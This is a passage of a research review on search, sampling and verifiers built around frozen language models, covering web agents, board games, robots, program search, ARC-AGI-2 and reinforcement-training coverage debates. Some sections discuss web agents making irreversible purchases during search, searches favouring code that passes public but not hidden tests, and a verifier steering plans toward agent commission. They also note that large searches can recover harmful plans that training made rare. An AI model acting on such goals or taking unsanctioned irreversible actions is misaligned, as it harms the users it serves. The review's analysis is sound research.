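Koh and colleagues' program returns to an earlier page by resetting the whole website and repeating the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose typed text or the position on the page. Researchers can reset a test site but not a real shop, where abandoning a branch of the search doesn't cancel an order it placed. In WebShop a run ends with a purchase, so a search with 30 runs could buy up to 30 products before choosing one.

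Zhou and colleagues state that LATS assumes the search can return to earlier states. This assumption holds when the state is only text, since the program can restore the earlier text and continue from there. It also holds for programming tasks if the code runs in an isolated environment.

Koh and colleagues suggest training a classifier to recognise destructive actions, or writing rules that block access to certain pages. Tree search makes such a filter easier to apply because the program can block an action before carrying it out. But some tasks require an irreversible action. A shopping agent must eventually place the order, so it would have to search first and buy only after choosing a product. The filter also has to be very reliable, because an agent that searches tries many more actions than an ordinary agent and so has more chances to make a harmful mistake.

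Another option, which Koh and colleagues propose as future work, is to simulate the website. A language model would predict the page that each possible click leads to, and a verifier would score the predictions. The program would carry out only the best click on the real site, look at the actual page and repeat the process. As in RAP, one wrong prediction can make everything that follows it wrong. A model also can't predict facts it has no way of knowing, such as today's price of a particular car. Simulation can help an agent avoid clicks with obviously bad consequences, but it lacks much of the new information that made real feedback useful.

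### Board games: search around the model and inside it

Predicting outcomes works much better when the rules are fixed and training examples are plentiful. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained MAV, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, from scratch on chess, a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, Connect Four and Hex. Its training data contained only games, so it can't hold a conversation. Given a position and a move, it writes out the new position, the legal moves and an estimated chance of winning for each.

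Those estimates came from strong game programs. For chess, the researchers used Stockfish, which measures an advantage $c$ in hundredths of a pawn, and converted its evaluations to winning chances:

$$\text{Win \%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}-1\right)$$

A one-pawn advantage becomes a 59% chance of winning, and a three-pawn advantage becomes 75%. MAV learned to predict these values, so it could already approximate much of Stockfish's evaluation before any search began. Its developers had trained it for these games, so it was not a frozen model in the sense used here.

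In external search, an ordinary program runs Monte Carlo tree search around MAV. The model supplies both the values and the rules, so the search does not call a game engine. This is possible because MAV rarely gets the rules wrong. On chess puzzles and on random positions unlike any real game, it updated the board correctly at least 99.6% of the time. If its output doesn't follow the required format, the program assigns that position a value of minus infinity and avoids it. For Hex, however, an engine supplied the rules because MAV had not learned to track that board well enough.

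Playing strength increased steadily with the number of simulations. The Elo ratings below come from a tournament between the systems, with plain Monte Carlo tree search and random play-outs set to 0.

| Chess player | Rating |
|---|---|
| MAV without search | 1367 |
| MAV, 100 simulations | 1435 |
| MAV, 500 simulations | 1592 |
| MAV, 2,000 simulations | 1707 |
| Stockfish, highest level tested | 1990 |

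A lead of 340 points corresponds to an expected score of about 88%, counting a draw as half a win. Search therefore greatly improved an already strong model. Schultz and colleagues call the result grandmaster level, but warn that their conversion to public chess ratings is inaccurate because MAV with search is too slow for the fast games used to calculate those ratings.

In internal search, the model writes out the search in a single reply. Schultz and colleagues trained MAV further on search trees converted to text, in which Stockfish had evaluated the positions. Given a search depth and a number of moves to consider, the resulting model lists promising moves and the opponent's best replies, then works backward to choose a move. In one example, it first ranked a queen move highest, then searched one step deeper and found the only winning move. The model produced a tree of the requested shape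 99.6% of the time, and it played better when it wrote larger trees.

External search uses a procedure that programmers wrote and can change without further training. In internal search, the model learns the procedure in training and holds it in its weights, and no outside program has to store or revisit positions. Success with internal search is therefore evidence about what MAV learned from worked examples of search. It doesn't show that an ordinary language model already contains a search procedure that the right prompt could trigger.

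### Frozen robot-control models

A robot can't search by trial and error on a real table because it can't undo some actions, such as spilling a drink. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore run the tree search in a simulator beforehand and use the results to train a small verifier. The robot can then act without the simulator or tree search.

Xie and colleagues first tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. Across several simulated tasks, the average success rate was 33% for one attempt and 92% for at least one success in 32 attempts. They conclude that the models can often produce suitable movements but cannot pick them out. This is good evidence of latent capability, since random arm movements would almost never complete these tasks. But every attempt began with a fresh scene, so a real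 robot could not achieve 92% by trying 32 times.

The verifier adds small trained parts to a language model with 0.8 billion parameters and makes five predictions of the long-term reward for each candidate action. If μ is their average, σ their spread and $p$ the share of samples that proposed the action, the program chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\mu - \lambda_1\sigma + \lambda_2\ln p$$

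For example, one instruction was to move a plate to the brown table, but it also mentioned an apple on the sofa. About 44% of the sampled plans went to the sofa first, and the verifier predicted a reward of −0.13 for them. Only 6% went for the plate, with a predicted reward of 0.29. With $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ and ignoring the spread, the scores are −0.21 and 0.02, so the program chose the rarer, correct plan, whereas a majority vote would have chosen the sofa.

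The cleanest results come from simulated household and navigation tasks, where the generators were general models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3.5. Xie and colleagues trained a separate verifier for each of the two sets of tasks and used it with five generators, all frozen. Success rose by an average of 15.4 points on household tasks and 13.2 on navigation. For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on navigation, they also removed parts of the system:

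| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| One candidate | 39.2% |
| Majority vote among candidates | 43.3% |
| Verifier trained on ordinary runs | 50.8% |
| Verifier trained on tree search | 56.1% |

Most of the gain came from having a trained verifier. Training it on tree search instead of ordinary runs added about 5 percentage points, or roughly six of the 120 test tasks.

The gains for detailed movement control were smaller. On 12 simulated tasks, the verifier raised the success rate of one robot model from 62.7% to 67.8% and of another from 77.7% to 79.7%. On a real two-armed robot, success rose from 107 to 139 of 250 trials. Before those trials, the researchers fine-tuned the robot model on 500 demonstrations and then trained the verifier further on the same recordings. Both sets of weights stayed fixed during the trials, so the comparison isolates the benefit of choosing among candidates, but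 it doesn't show how the original robot model would have performed.

### Searching over complete programs

Code is well suited to search because a computer can run it, measure the result and start again without lasting effects. LATS treated each complete program as one node in the search tree. The model first wrote four tests for each problem, and the search used the share of tests passed as its reward. On the HumanEval programming problems, GPT-3.5 solved 83.8% with LATS, compared with 56.9% with ReAct and 68.1% with Reflexion. LATS raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 92.7%, only about three problems more than Reflexion's 91.0%. The computer ran the tests correctly, but the model had written them, so a misunderstanding of the problem could affect both the program and its tests.

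When a program fails some tests, the search can have the model either correct it or write a new one. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) introduces AB-MCTS, which uses the test results to choose between these options. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search fixes the number of branches at each position, whereas AB-MCTS can always generate another. It estimates the range of scores that each option might produce, draws one random score from each range and follows the option with the highest. Suppose corrections to one program usually pass 60% to 70% of the tests, while new programs pass anywhere from 10% to 80%. The search will mostly correct the existing program but sometimes try a new one.

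Misaki and colleagues used frozen models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on competition programming and machine-learning engineering. They report consistently better results than repeated sampling and ordinary Monte Carlo tree search with the same budget. The method needs a useful score during the search. In a programming contest, this may be the share of public tests passed. Hidden tests decide the final result, so the search can still favour a program that passes the public tests but fails the hidden ones.

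FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, use a similar loop to look for new results in mathematics and computing. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). In FunSearch, a person writes a scoring program and a program outline with one function left open. A frozen language model receives some of the best versions of that function so far and writes a new one. The computer runs the new version, scores the result and stores the version if it works. Later prompts draw on the stored versions.

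One of FunSearch's discoveries is a large cap set. A cap set here is a collection of eight-digit lists, with every digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. FunSearch found one with 512 lists, when the largest known had 496. Anyone can verify this without trusting the model. For any two lists, only one third list would break the rule, so a program just has to check that this list is absent for each of the 130,816 pairs.

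AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, can change larger pieces of code. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method requires when applied twice.

Unlike the step-level tree search in Tree of Thoughts, program search of this kind makes every candidate a complete program, so the verifier never has to score an unfinished one. A new candidate can combine ideas from several earlier ones, whereas a branch in a tree has a single parent. Program search also uses all its compute on one problem and needs only one excellent result, so it can tolerate a very high failure rate. The new cap set shows that the model could propose useful code when shown good earlier versions, but not that it could find the set from a plain description of the problem.

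### ARC-AGI-2: many candidates without a sound final check

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A program can check a proposed rule against the examples, but many wrong rules fit the examples and fail on the new grid. The benchmark allows two guesses per puzzle.

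*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system built from existing models, mainly GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, without further training. It generates up to 29 candidate answers by reasoning in text, working from images or writing code. If the early candidates agree, it skips the more expensive methods. Three language models then act as judges. Each reads the reasoning behind all the candidates together, then gives 2 points to its first choice and 1 point to its second. The system submits the two grids with the most points as its guesses.

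In early February 2026, this system had the highest verified score on the benchmark's semi-private puzzles, 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. The best single models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54.2% and 54.0%. On the 120 public puzzles, the system scored 76.1%. Having judges read all the reasoning side by side solved seven more test cases there than a majority vote, for 13% of the system's total cost. Even if each of those cases decided a whole puzzle, a majority vote would still have scored about 70%. This suggests that generating many different candidates raised the score more than the judges did.

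Land also found that repeatedly asking models to refine their answers made the results worse, because the candidates became less varied. The success of AB-MCTS does not necessarily contradict this, because the feedback is different. A failed programming test can show what needs correcting. In ARC-AGI-2, a rule that already fits every example gives the model no such clue, so refinement can keep it working on a wrong idea. Selection also fails when every candidate is wrong, as all 29 were on one puzzle about shapes resembling spaceships.

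Such a lead may not last. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, Land's system scored 94.5% at $11.40 per puzzle, but ARC Prize has since verified a 98% score for a single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle.

### What outside feedback adds

| System | What guides the choice | Weights trained for the task |
|---|---|---|
| LATS | Results of actions and the generator's scores | None |
| Koh and colleagues' web search | GPT-4o's scores for real pages | None |
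| MAV, external search | MAV's predicted values | The whole model, on games |
| MAV, internal search | Values MAV writes in its reply | The whole model, on games and search trees |
| Xie and colleagues, household and navigation tasks | A verifier trained in a simulator | The verifier |
| Xie and colleagues, real robot | The same kind of verifier, trained further on recordings | The verifier and the robot model |
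| AB-MCTS | Tests or another score | None |
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | Scores from running code | None |
| Land's system | Judges comparing candidates | None |

Most of these systems could easily try an action, see a meaningful result and return to an earlier state. Wei and colleagues likewise conclude that tree search works best when the final result can be checked reliably, and they cite typical gains of 10% to 40% over a single answer in mathematics and programming. When researchers couldn't make repeated attempts in the real world, they used a simulator or a model that had learned the rules. Land's system worked without a sound final check, but it used several of the strongest models of the time and had a large budget.

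Search over a frozen model can find solutions that were not already in the model's weights, because a web page or a rejected answer can supply information the model lacked. A failed search is also hard to interpret, since a web agent limited to five actions will fail a task that needs ten, however capable its model is.

Changing only the generator shows its contribution more clearly. Xie and colleagues' household tests allow this comparison because all five generators used the same verifier. The verifier improved every model's success rate by at least about 12 points. But success with the verifier ranged from 37% for a small Gemma model to 64% for the largest Qwen model, which did better without the verifier than the Gemma model did with it.

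## Comparisons with repeated sampling and with reasoning training

A search system may solve more problems than its generator does in one attempt only because it finds answers the generator would have written given enough tries. To help test this, researchers draw hundreds or thousands of independent answers without search, or train the model to reason and look for problems that only the trained version can solve.

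### Thousands of samples per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from frozen models. On 128 MATH problems, Llama 3 8B reached the correct final answer at least once for 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and for 98.44% with 10,000. On competitive programming problems, Gemma 2B solved 0.02% with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs to fix, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%.

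For most models and tasks, coverage $c$ after $k$ samples roughly followed

$$c \approx \exp(a k^b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to each curve. Growth is slow because a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, 50 samples will almost certainly include a correct answer. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, even 10,000 samples include one only 63% of the time. Each tenfold increase in samples therefore mostly adds problems that are about ten times as hard for the model.

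Finding these rare answers among thousands of wrong ones was much harder. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage on MATH rose by over 15 percentage points, but accuracy with voting or a reward model improved at most from 40.50% to 41.41%. Voting can't pick out a correct answer that appears once in 10,000 samples, and the reward model couldn't either.

With an automatic checker, sampling a cheap model several times can solve more faults for less money than sampling an expensive model once. Five attempts per fault with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.62% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% for $51. However, the five-attempt figure counts a fault as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests. A programmer with a new fault often has no such tests and would have to choose among the five repairs.

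### Ruling out lucky guesses

Guessing can inflate pass@k even when a problem has far more possible answers than a multiple-choice question. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing has a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 tries, and a 63% chance in 1,000 tries. A language model can do better than random guessing without solving the problem, because some numbers are more plausible than others.

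Guessing may explain some of the results from Brown and colleagues' weakest models. The tiny Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000, but no Pythia model solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training. Guessing would produce the same pattern, though, because a guess can hit the right number but will almost never produce a program that passes every test.

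One way to control for guessing is to read the reasoning. Brown and colleagues graded 105 of Llama 3 8B's solutions to GSM8K problems, all with final answers that matched the official ones. The reasoning was valid in 96 and invalid in 6, and the other 3 belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. Excluding that problem, 11 of 12 solutions were valid even on problems that the model got right at most 10% of the time. This is good evidence that Llama 3 8B was mostly solving these grade-school problems, but guessing could matter more on harder ones.

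Brown and colleagues also ran a stricter test, using 130 problems for which the model had to write a formal proof that Lean would accept. Coverage again rose with more samples, and with enough of them Llama 3 8B solved more problems than GPT-4o did in a single attempt. These proofs are some of the best evidence of latent capability, because the weights were fixed, nothing guided the sampling, and a wrong argument could not count as a success.

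Even a genuine success shows only that the model can reach the solution. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out that pass@k does not measure how probability is spread across lines of reasoning. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and one that solves it half the time can both have a pass@10,000 of 100%.

### Whether reinforcement training adds ability

Developers now commonly train models to reason by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each right or wrong, and training updates the weights to make the correct answers more likely. GRPO, a widely used version, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If all the answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

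Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark tested when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model (one trained only to continue text) led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for programming, where guessing a correct answer is nearly impossible. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

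Yue and colleagues also read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions on the only two problems where Yue and colleagues checked this.

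They conclude that reinforcement training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had. In contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from a stronger model scored clearly higher than its base model at every number of attempts, so it had learned something from the stronger model that repeated sampling did not bring out of the base model.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss of coverage that training can cause to borderline problems that the base model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers contains a correct one only about 8% of the time, so training may settle on a wrong approach before a correct one appears.

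The paper on Amortized Reasoning Tree Search (ARTS) describes a related effect. Reinforcement raises the probability of the correct answers that are sampled, which lowers the probability of the others because all the probabilities add up to 1. In the simplified model of Hong and colleagues, each update divides the probability of an unsampled answer by $1+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ depends on the rewards and probabilities of the sampled answers. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, even a correct answer falls to 39% of its original probability after ten updates in which it is not sampled. This fits their measurements, in which the most common correct solutions became about 1.6 times as likely over 300 training steps, while the rarest fell to about a third of their original probability. The simplified model does not account for similar solutions also becoming more likely when one is reinforced, which can happen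 because the same weights produce all the answers.

### Replies to the coverage results

One reply is that ordinary pass@k overstates base models' reasoning ability. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduces CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if a sample has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. The researchers found many cases in which a 32-billion-parameter base model reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

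This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' hand checks, which required only one valid solution per problem, so a base model can pass even if most of its correct answers are lucky. But an 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning for CoT-Pass@K, and its errors could affect the comparison.

Lucky guessing can also favour the base model because its answers vary more, which gives it more chances to hit the right one. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that in 16 attempts at an AIME problem, a base model gave 9.4 different final answers on average and its trained version gave 8.0. This advantage could become important over hundreds of attempts.

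Another reply is that total coverage can hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during training, but it lost a larger number that it could solve before, so total coverage fell.

Failing 256 times doesn't show that the model could never succeed. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256, so a fresh set of 256 samples from the same base model would solve nearly a quarter of such problems. A second experiment avoids this problem. When the researchers updated the model only on the group of problems with no successes in eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. This is the clearest evidence against Yue and colleagues' result, because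 it compares coverage on whole benchmarks instead of on problems selected because the base model failed them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that a suitable sequence of training problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured how many tokens a base model needs from the trained model. At each step, their program compared the two models' most likely tokens. Where these differed, it used the trained model's token, and otherwise it sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, yet accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%.

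With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, while the base and trained models each solved about 61%. Only its lead over the trained model was statistically significant. Training had therefore taught the model useful choices even though it hadn't increased the model's own coverage. Zhang, Lu and colleagues do not conclude that training created solutions the base model could never have written. The result suggests that the base model could carry out most of a solution but often failed to make a few important choices.

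### Sampling likely answers from a frozen model

If reinforcement training mainly makes good answers more likely, a different sampling rule might have the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which aims to draw each complete answer $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is the answer's ordinary probability under the model and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. This shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones.

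Lowering the temperature is similar, but it applies the power to one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin with *a* or *b*. One answer begins with *a* and has probability 0.4, while three begin with *b* and have probability 0.2 each. With $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling weights *a* by $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and *b* by $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so it usually chooses *b*. Power sampling weights *a* by $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and *b* by $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so it usually chooses *a*, which leads to the single most likely answer. Power sampling thus needs no verifier to account for what can follow a token.

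A program can't calculate these probabilities exactly, because it would have to sum over every possible answer, so Karan and Du used a standard approximation, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program takes the text so far, picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything from there. It compares the two versions' probabilities, correcting for how likely the model was to propose each, and keeps one. A more probable version has a better chance of being kept. The program does this ten times, then adds another block of text and repeats the process.

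These results are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For comparison, Karan and Du used a version of the model trained with GRPO on MATH problems. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

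Power sampling came within 4 points of the trained model on MATH-500 and beat it on HumanEval, a coding benchmark outside that model's training. But lowering the temperature alone produced two thirds of the trained model's gain on MATH-500, and power sampling added another fifth. Power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens as a single answer, and the table doesn't include a vote among nine ordinary answers, which would use about as many tokens.

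Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that best-of-N with suitable scoring largely reproduced the gains from power sampling, and that the approximation does not reach its target distribution with a realistic amount of computation. When they trained a model to match the target more closely, the gains were noisy and depended on the model and the task. They conclude that power sampling works by finding answers to which the model already assigns high probability, and that the exact power distribution contributes little to the gains.

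Zhang, Lu and colleagues also obtained much smaller gains than Karan and Du. On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement training raised it to 84.4%. On AIME problems, which need longer answers, power sampling gave no consistent improvement over always taking the most likely token, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. Part of the difference from Karan and Du's result comes from the baseline, because their ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature in the Zhang, Lu and colleagues study. The trained model in that study also had a larger lead over its baseline than Karan and Du's did.

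*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reduces the waiting time more than tenfold and presents its results as strong evidence that the abilities credited to reinforcement learning are largely latent in the base model. This interpretation is reasonable for the part of reinforcement learning's gain that power sampling reproduces, since power sampling adds no information from a verifier or training. The AIME results show that this part can be small on hard problems.

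### ARTS: a frozen generator and a trained verifier

In ARTS, Hong and colleagues trained a verifier instead of changing the generator or its sampling rule. The generator is a frozen Qwen2.5-7B, and the verifier is a 1.5-billion-parameter model with about 0.3% of its weights adjusted. The verifier learns to give each partial solution a score equal to the sum of the scores of its observed next steps. A correct ending scores 10 and a wrong one 0.1. If a partial solution has one correct and one wrong continuation in the training data, its target is 10.1, whereas averaging the two would give about 5. A single success therefore keeps the score high even if many other continuations fail.

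On MATH-500, one answer from the frozen generator was right 57.7% of the time. Choosing the best of 16 answers with ARTS raised this to 74.6%, almost the same as the 74.7% for one answer from the generator after GRPO training. An ordinary process reward model reached 73.8%, so most of the improvement did not depend on ARTS's training method. The results table also lists 73.9% for the base model with 16 samples, but its note on how the answer was chosen is unclear. If this was a practical method without a trained verifier, ARTS improved on it by less than one point.

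The comparison with GRPO also uses unequal compute, since ARTS generates 16 answers and scores them all. In these tests, ARTS ranked complete, independently sampled answers and did not search a tree, despite its name.

Hong and colleagues emphasise the problems that the GRPO-trained model never solved in 16 attempts. ARTS got 6.9% of these right, compared with 2.7% for a random choice among the base model's answers and 1.7% for the other trained verifiers. These percentages would fit a set of 58 problems, with ARTS solving four and the other verifiers one each. The reported share of the possible gain implies that the base model's 16 samples included a correct answer for about 11 of the 58. The claim that ARTS recovers rare solutions therefore rests on about three extra problems.

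The effect was larger on problems where at most 2 of 16 sampled answers were correct. ARTS got 27.0% of these right, compared with 8.5% for random choice. This is evidence that a verifier can pick out rare correct answers. But ordinary sampling had already produced all of those answers, so the result doesn't show that ARTS can find solutions that sampling misses. Hong and colleagues call ARTS "a selector, not a creator" and accept this limit.

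### Search inside one long answer

DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, describes an unsuccessful attempt to use Monte Carlo tree search in training. The team had a model mark the steps of its reasoning, searched over those steps using a value model, and planned to train both models repeatedly on the solutions found. Because text has far more possible continuations than chess, they limited the number of branches at each position, which could trap the search among mediocre solutions. The value model, which guided every step, was also hard to train well.

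DeepSeek concluded that tree search could improve answers when combined with an already trained value model, but that repeated self-improvement through search remained difficult. That difficulty concerns training, so it doesn't count against search over a frozen model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues cite this result in their work on visit counts, along with later evidence that tree-based training gives only modest gains over GRPO-style methods.

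R1 and similar models instead backtrack within a single long answer, often after writing "Wait". The failed attempt stays in the text, where it can help or mislead the model's later reasoning. The model's own output determines when it checks its work, goes back and stops.

In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' AIME experiment, the trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times. The trained model's answers were about 6,500 tokens long, twice the base model's 3,250. In one borrowed correction, the trained model's "Wait" came just after the sum 404 + 405 = 809 and led to a check for double counting.

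When a program forced the base model to write the same word, "Wait", at a common kind of transition, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The word is useful only at the right moment, and this fixed rule often interrupted reasoning that was going well. The researchers suggest that training may improve the model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong. In an outside search, the verifier and the program would do this instead.

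### Puzzles without outside help, and what search still adds

Reasoning training has greatly improved performance on some of the original puzzles. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* reported that o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, solved 97.8% of Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of Mystery Blocksworld problems without outside help. GPT-4 had solved 40% and 4% in Stechly and colleagues' tests. This leaves little for an outside search to improve on ordinary Blocksworld. None of the studies discussed here tested a reasoning model on Yao and colleagues' 100 Game of 24 problems, so GPT-4's 4% with chain of thought is only a historical baseline.

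AIME problems leave more room for improvement. The table shows Zhang, Lu and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four years of the competition:

| Model | One answer | Vote among 16 | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.0% | 16.7% | 30.0% |
| Trained by reinforcement | 19.3% | 25.8% | 40.0% |

A single answer from the trained model was more accurate than a vote among 16 base-model answers, which took about eight times as many tokens. Voting also helped the trained model, and a perfect verifier could have raised its accuracy to 40%. Training and repeated sampling can therefore be combined, although the table doesn't show whether a tree search would do better than a vote.

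When the two models generated about the same number of tokens, the trained model did better with a few attempts, but the base model did better with hundreds of attempts and a perfect verifier. In a separate run, 64 answers from the trained model covered 51.9% of the problems, and 128 answers from the base model covered 52.5%. With twice as many answers from each, the trained model covered 57.1% and the base model 61.6%. These figures leave out the compute used for training and may include lucky guesses.

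Xu and colleagues found that outside checking can still help reasoning models on planning problems, but their comparison did not hold the number of tokens equal. To measure the value of search, researchers would have to compare one long answer, a vote among shorter answers and a guided tree search, using the same reasoning model and the same total number of tokens for each. None of the studies discussed here made this comparison with a leading model of 2026.

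### Which results favour "elicited" and which favour "added"

With unlimited samples, a language model could eventually write almost any text, so "already in the weights" is meaningful only with a stated budget. For a budget of thousands of samples, the Lean proofs are the best evidence that the ability was already in the weights. Power sampling also provides good evidence of this for the gains it achieves, because it uses only the model's own probabilities. Yue and colleagues' results support the view that much reinforcement training also elicits existing ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports this view too, concluding that training changed a model's final output probabilities without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

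Distillation is the clearest case of added ability, since the new solutions come from a stronger model. The coverage gains from training on the hardest problems also suggest added ability, at least for a budget of 256 attempts. ARTS adds a trained verifier to identify which answers are reliable, while the frozen generator produces all the answers.

Coverage of short numerical answers can't settle the question unless someone checks the reasoning. A solution that first appears after training could be new to the model or just too rare to have shown up in a few hundred samples. The same uncertainty applies to o1-preview's Blocksworld score, because OpenAI has not released the base model, so outside researchers can't measure how often it solves the same problems.

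## Where the goal comes from when a predictor is searched

Whether a frozen model already had an ability is separate from what a system uses that ability for. A model trained only to continue text need not have the goal of winning a game or saving money, but a search built around it can work toward either. The search chooses among the model's proposals by the standard the verifier applies, so replacing the verifier can direct the same weights toward a different goal.

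### One set of plans, two verifiers

Suppose a program prompts a model for ways to travel from Paris to Rome without specifying what the traveller cares about. The model proposes four kinds of plan, which two verifiers can rank. One is a short program that ranks plans by lowest price, and the other ranks them by highest commission for the travel agent.

| Plan | Generator's probability | Price | Commission |
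|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flight | 60% | €140 | €6 |
| Train with two changes | 25% | €110 | €3 |
| Overnight coach | 10% | €50 | €1 |
| Flight with a hotel package | 5% | €290 | €35 |

With best-of-16, the price verifier returns the coach 81% of the time, and the commission verifier returns the hotel package 56% of the time. With 64 samples, these figures rise to 99.9% and 96%. The generator's probabilities are the same throughout, so neither result is evidence that the model prefers cheap travel or high commissions.

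In a tree search, the verifier also affects what the generator writes. If the first step is to choose a means of transport, the price verifier may drop the flights and the commission verifier may drop the coach. The generator then continues different branches in the two searches and produces plans in one that it never produces in the other.

However, a verifier can direct a search only towards goals that some of the generator's proposals already serve. The price verifier would rank a €20 shared car first, but the search is unlikely to find that plan if the generator almost never proposes it.

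### What the prompt and the weights contribute

RAP's Blocksworld tests come close to searching a pure predictor, because Meta had trained the generator, LLaMA-33B, only to predict text. The prompt described the arrangement of blocks to reach, so the model already tended to give higher probability to moves that led there. The goal therefore entered the system through both the prompt and the scaffold's count of goal conditions met. The search did better with the model's action probabilities alone than with the count alone.

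With self-evaluation, the model judges its own plans, so the search needs no separate program. In the travel example, a second prompt could ask the same model which plan suits somebody with little money. A person still chooses the goal, but how the model interprets it depends on the weights. One model might pick the coach, while another might reject it as too tiring and pick the train. Changing the prompt's wording can change the goal without changing the weights, but nobody can tell exactly what the goal is from the wording alone.

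Few of today's generators are pure predictors. Developers train most of them to follow instructions and also train many with reinforcement learning, which changes the plans they propose. Suppose such training cuts the probability of a harmful plan from 5% to 0.05%. The chance that a set of 64 samples includes the plan would then fall from 96% to 3%. This would give some protection against a verifier that favours the plan, but a larger search would weaken that protection. With 5,000 samples, the chance would be 92%.

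The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. The verifier selects among the goals that the generator's proposals can serve, and its influence grows with the amount of search.

### Simulators and agents

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, gave an influential account of models without goals of their own. It compares a language model to the laws of physics, which determine how a person moves and how a rock falls without sharing the person's aims. A model can likewise write a character who makes plans and, in the same scene, an opponent who frustrates them. janus distinguishes the trained network from the "effective agent", the character whose behaviour appears in the text, and argues that earlier writing on AI safety tended to conflate the two. According to the essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis", a predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any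 degree of skill up to the limit of its own power.

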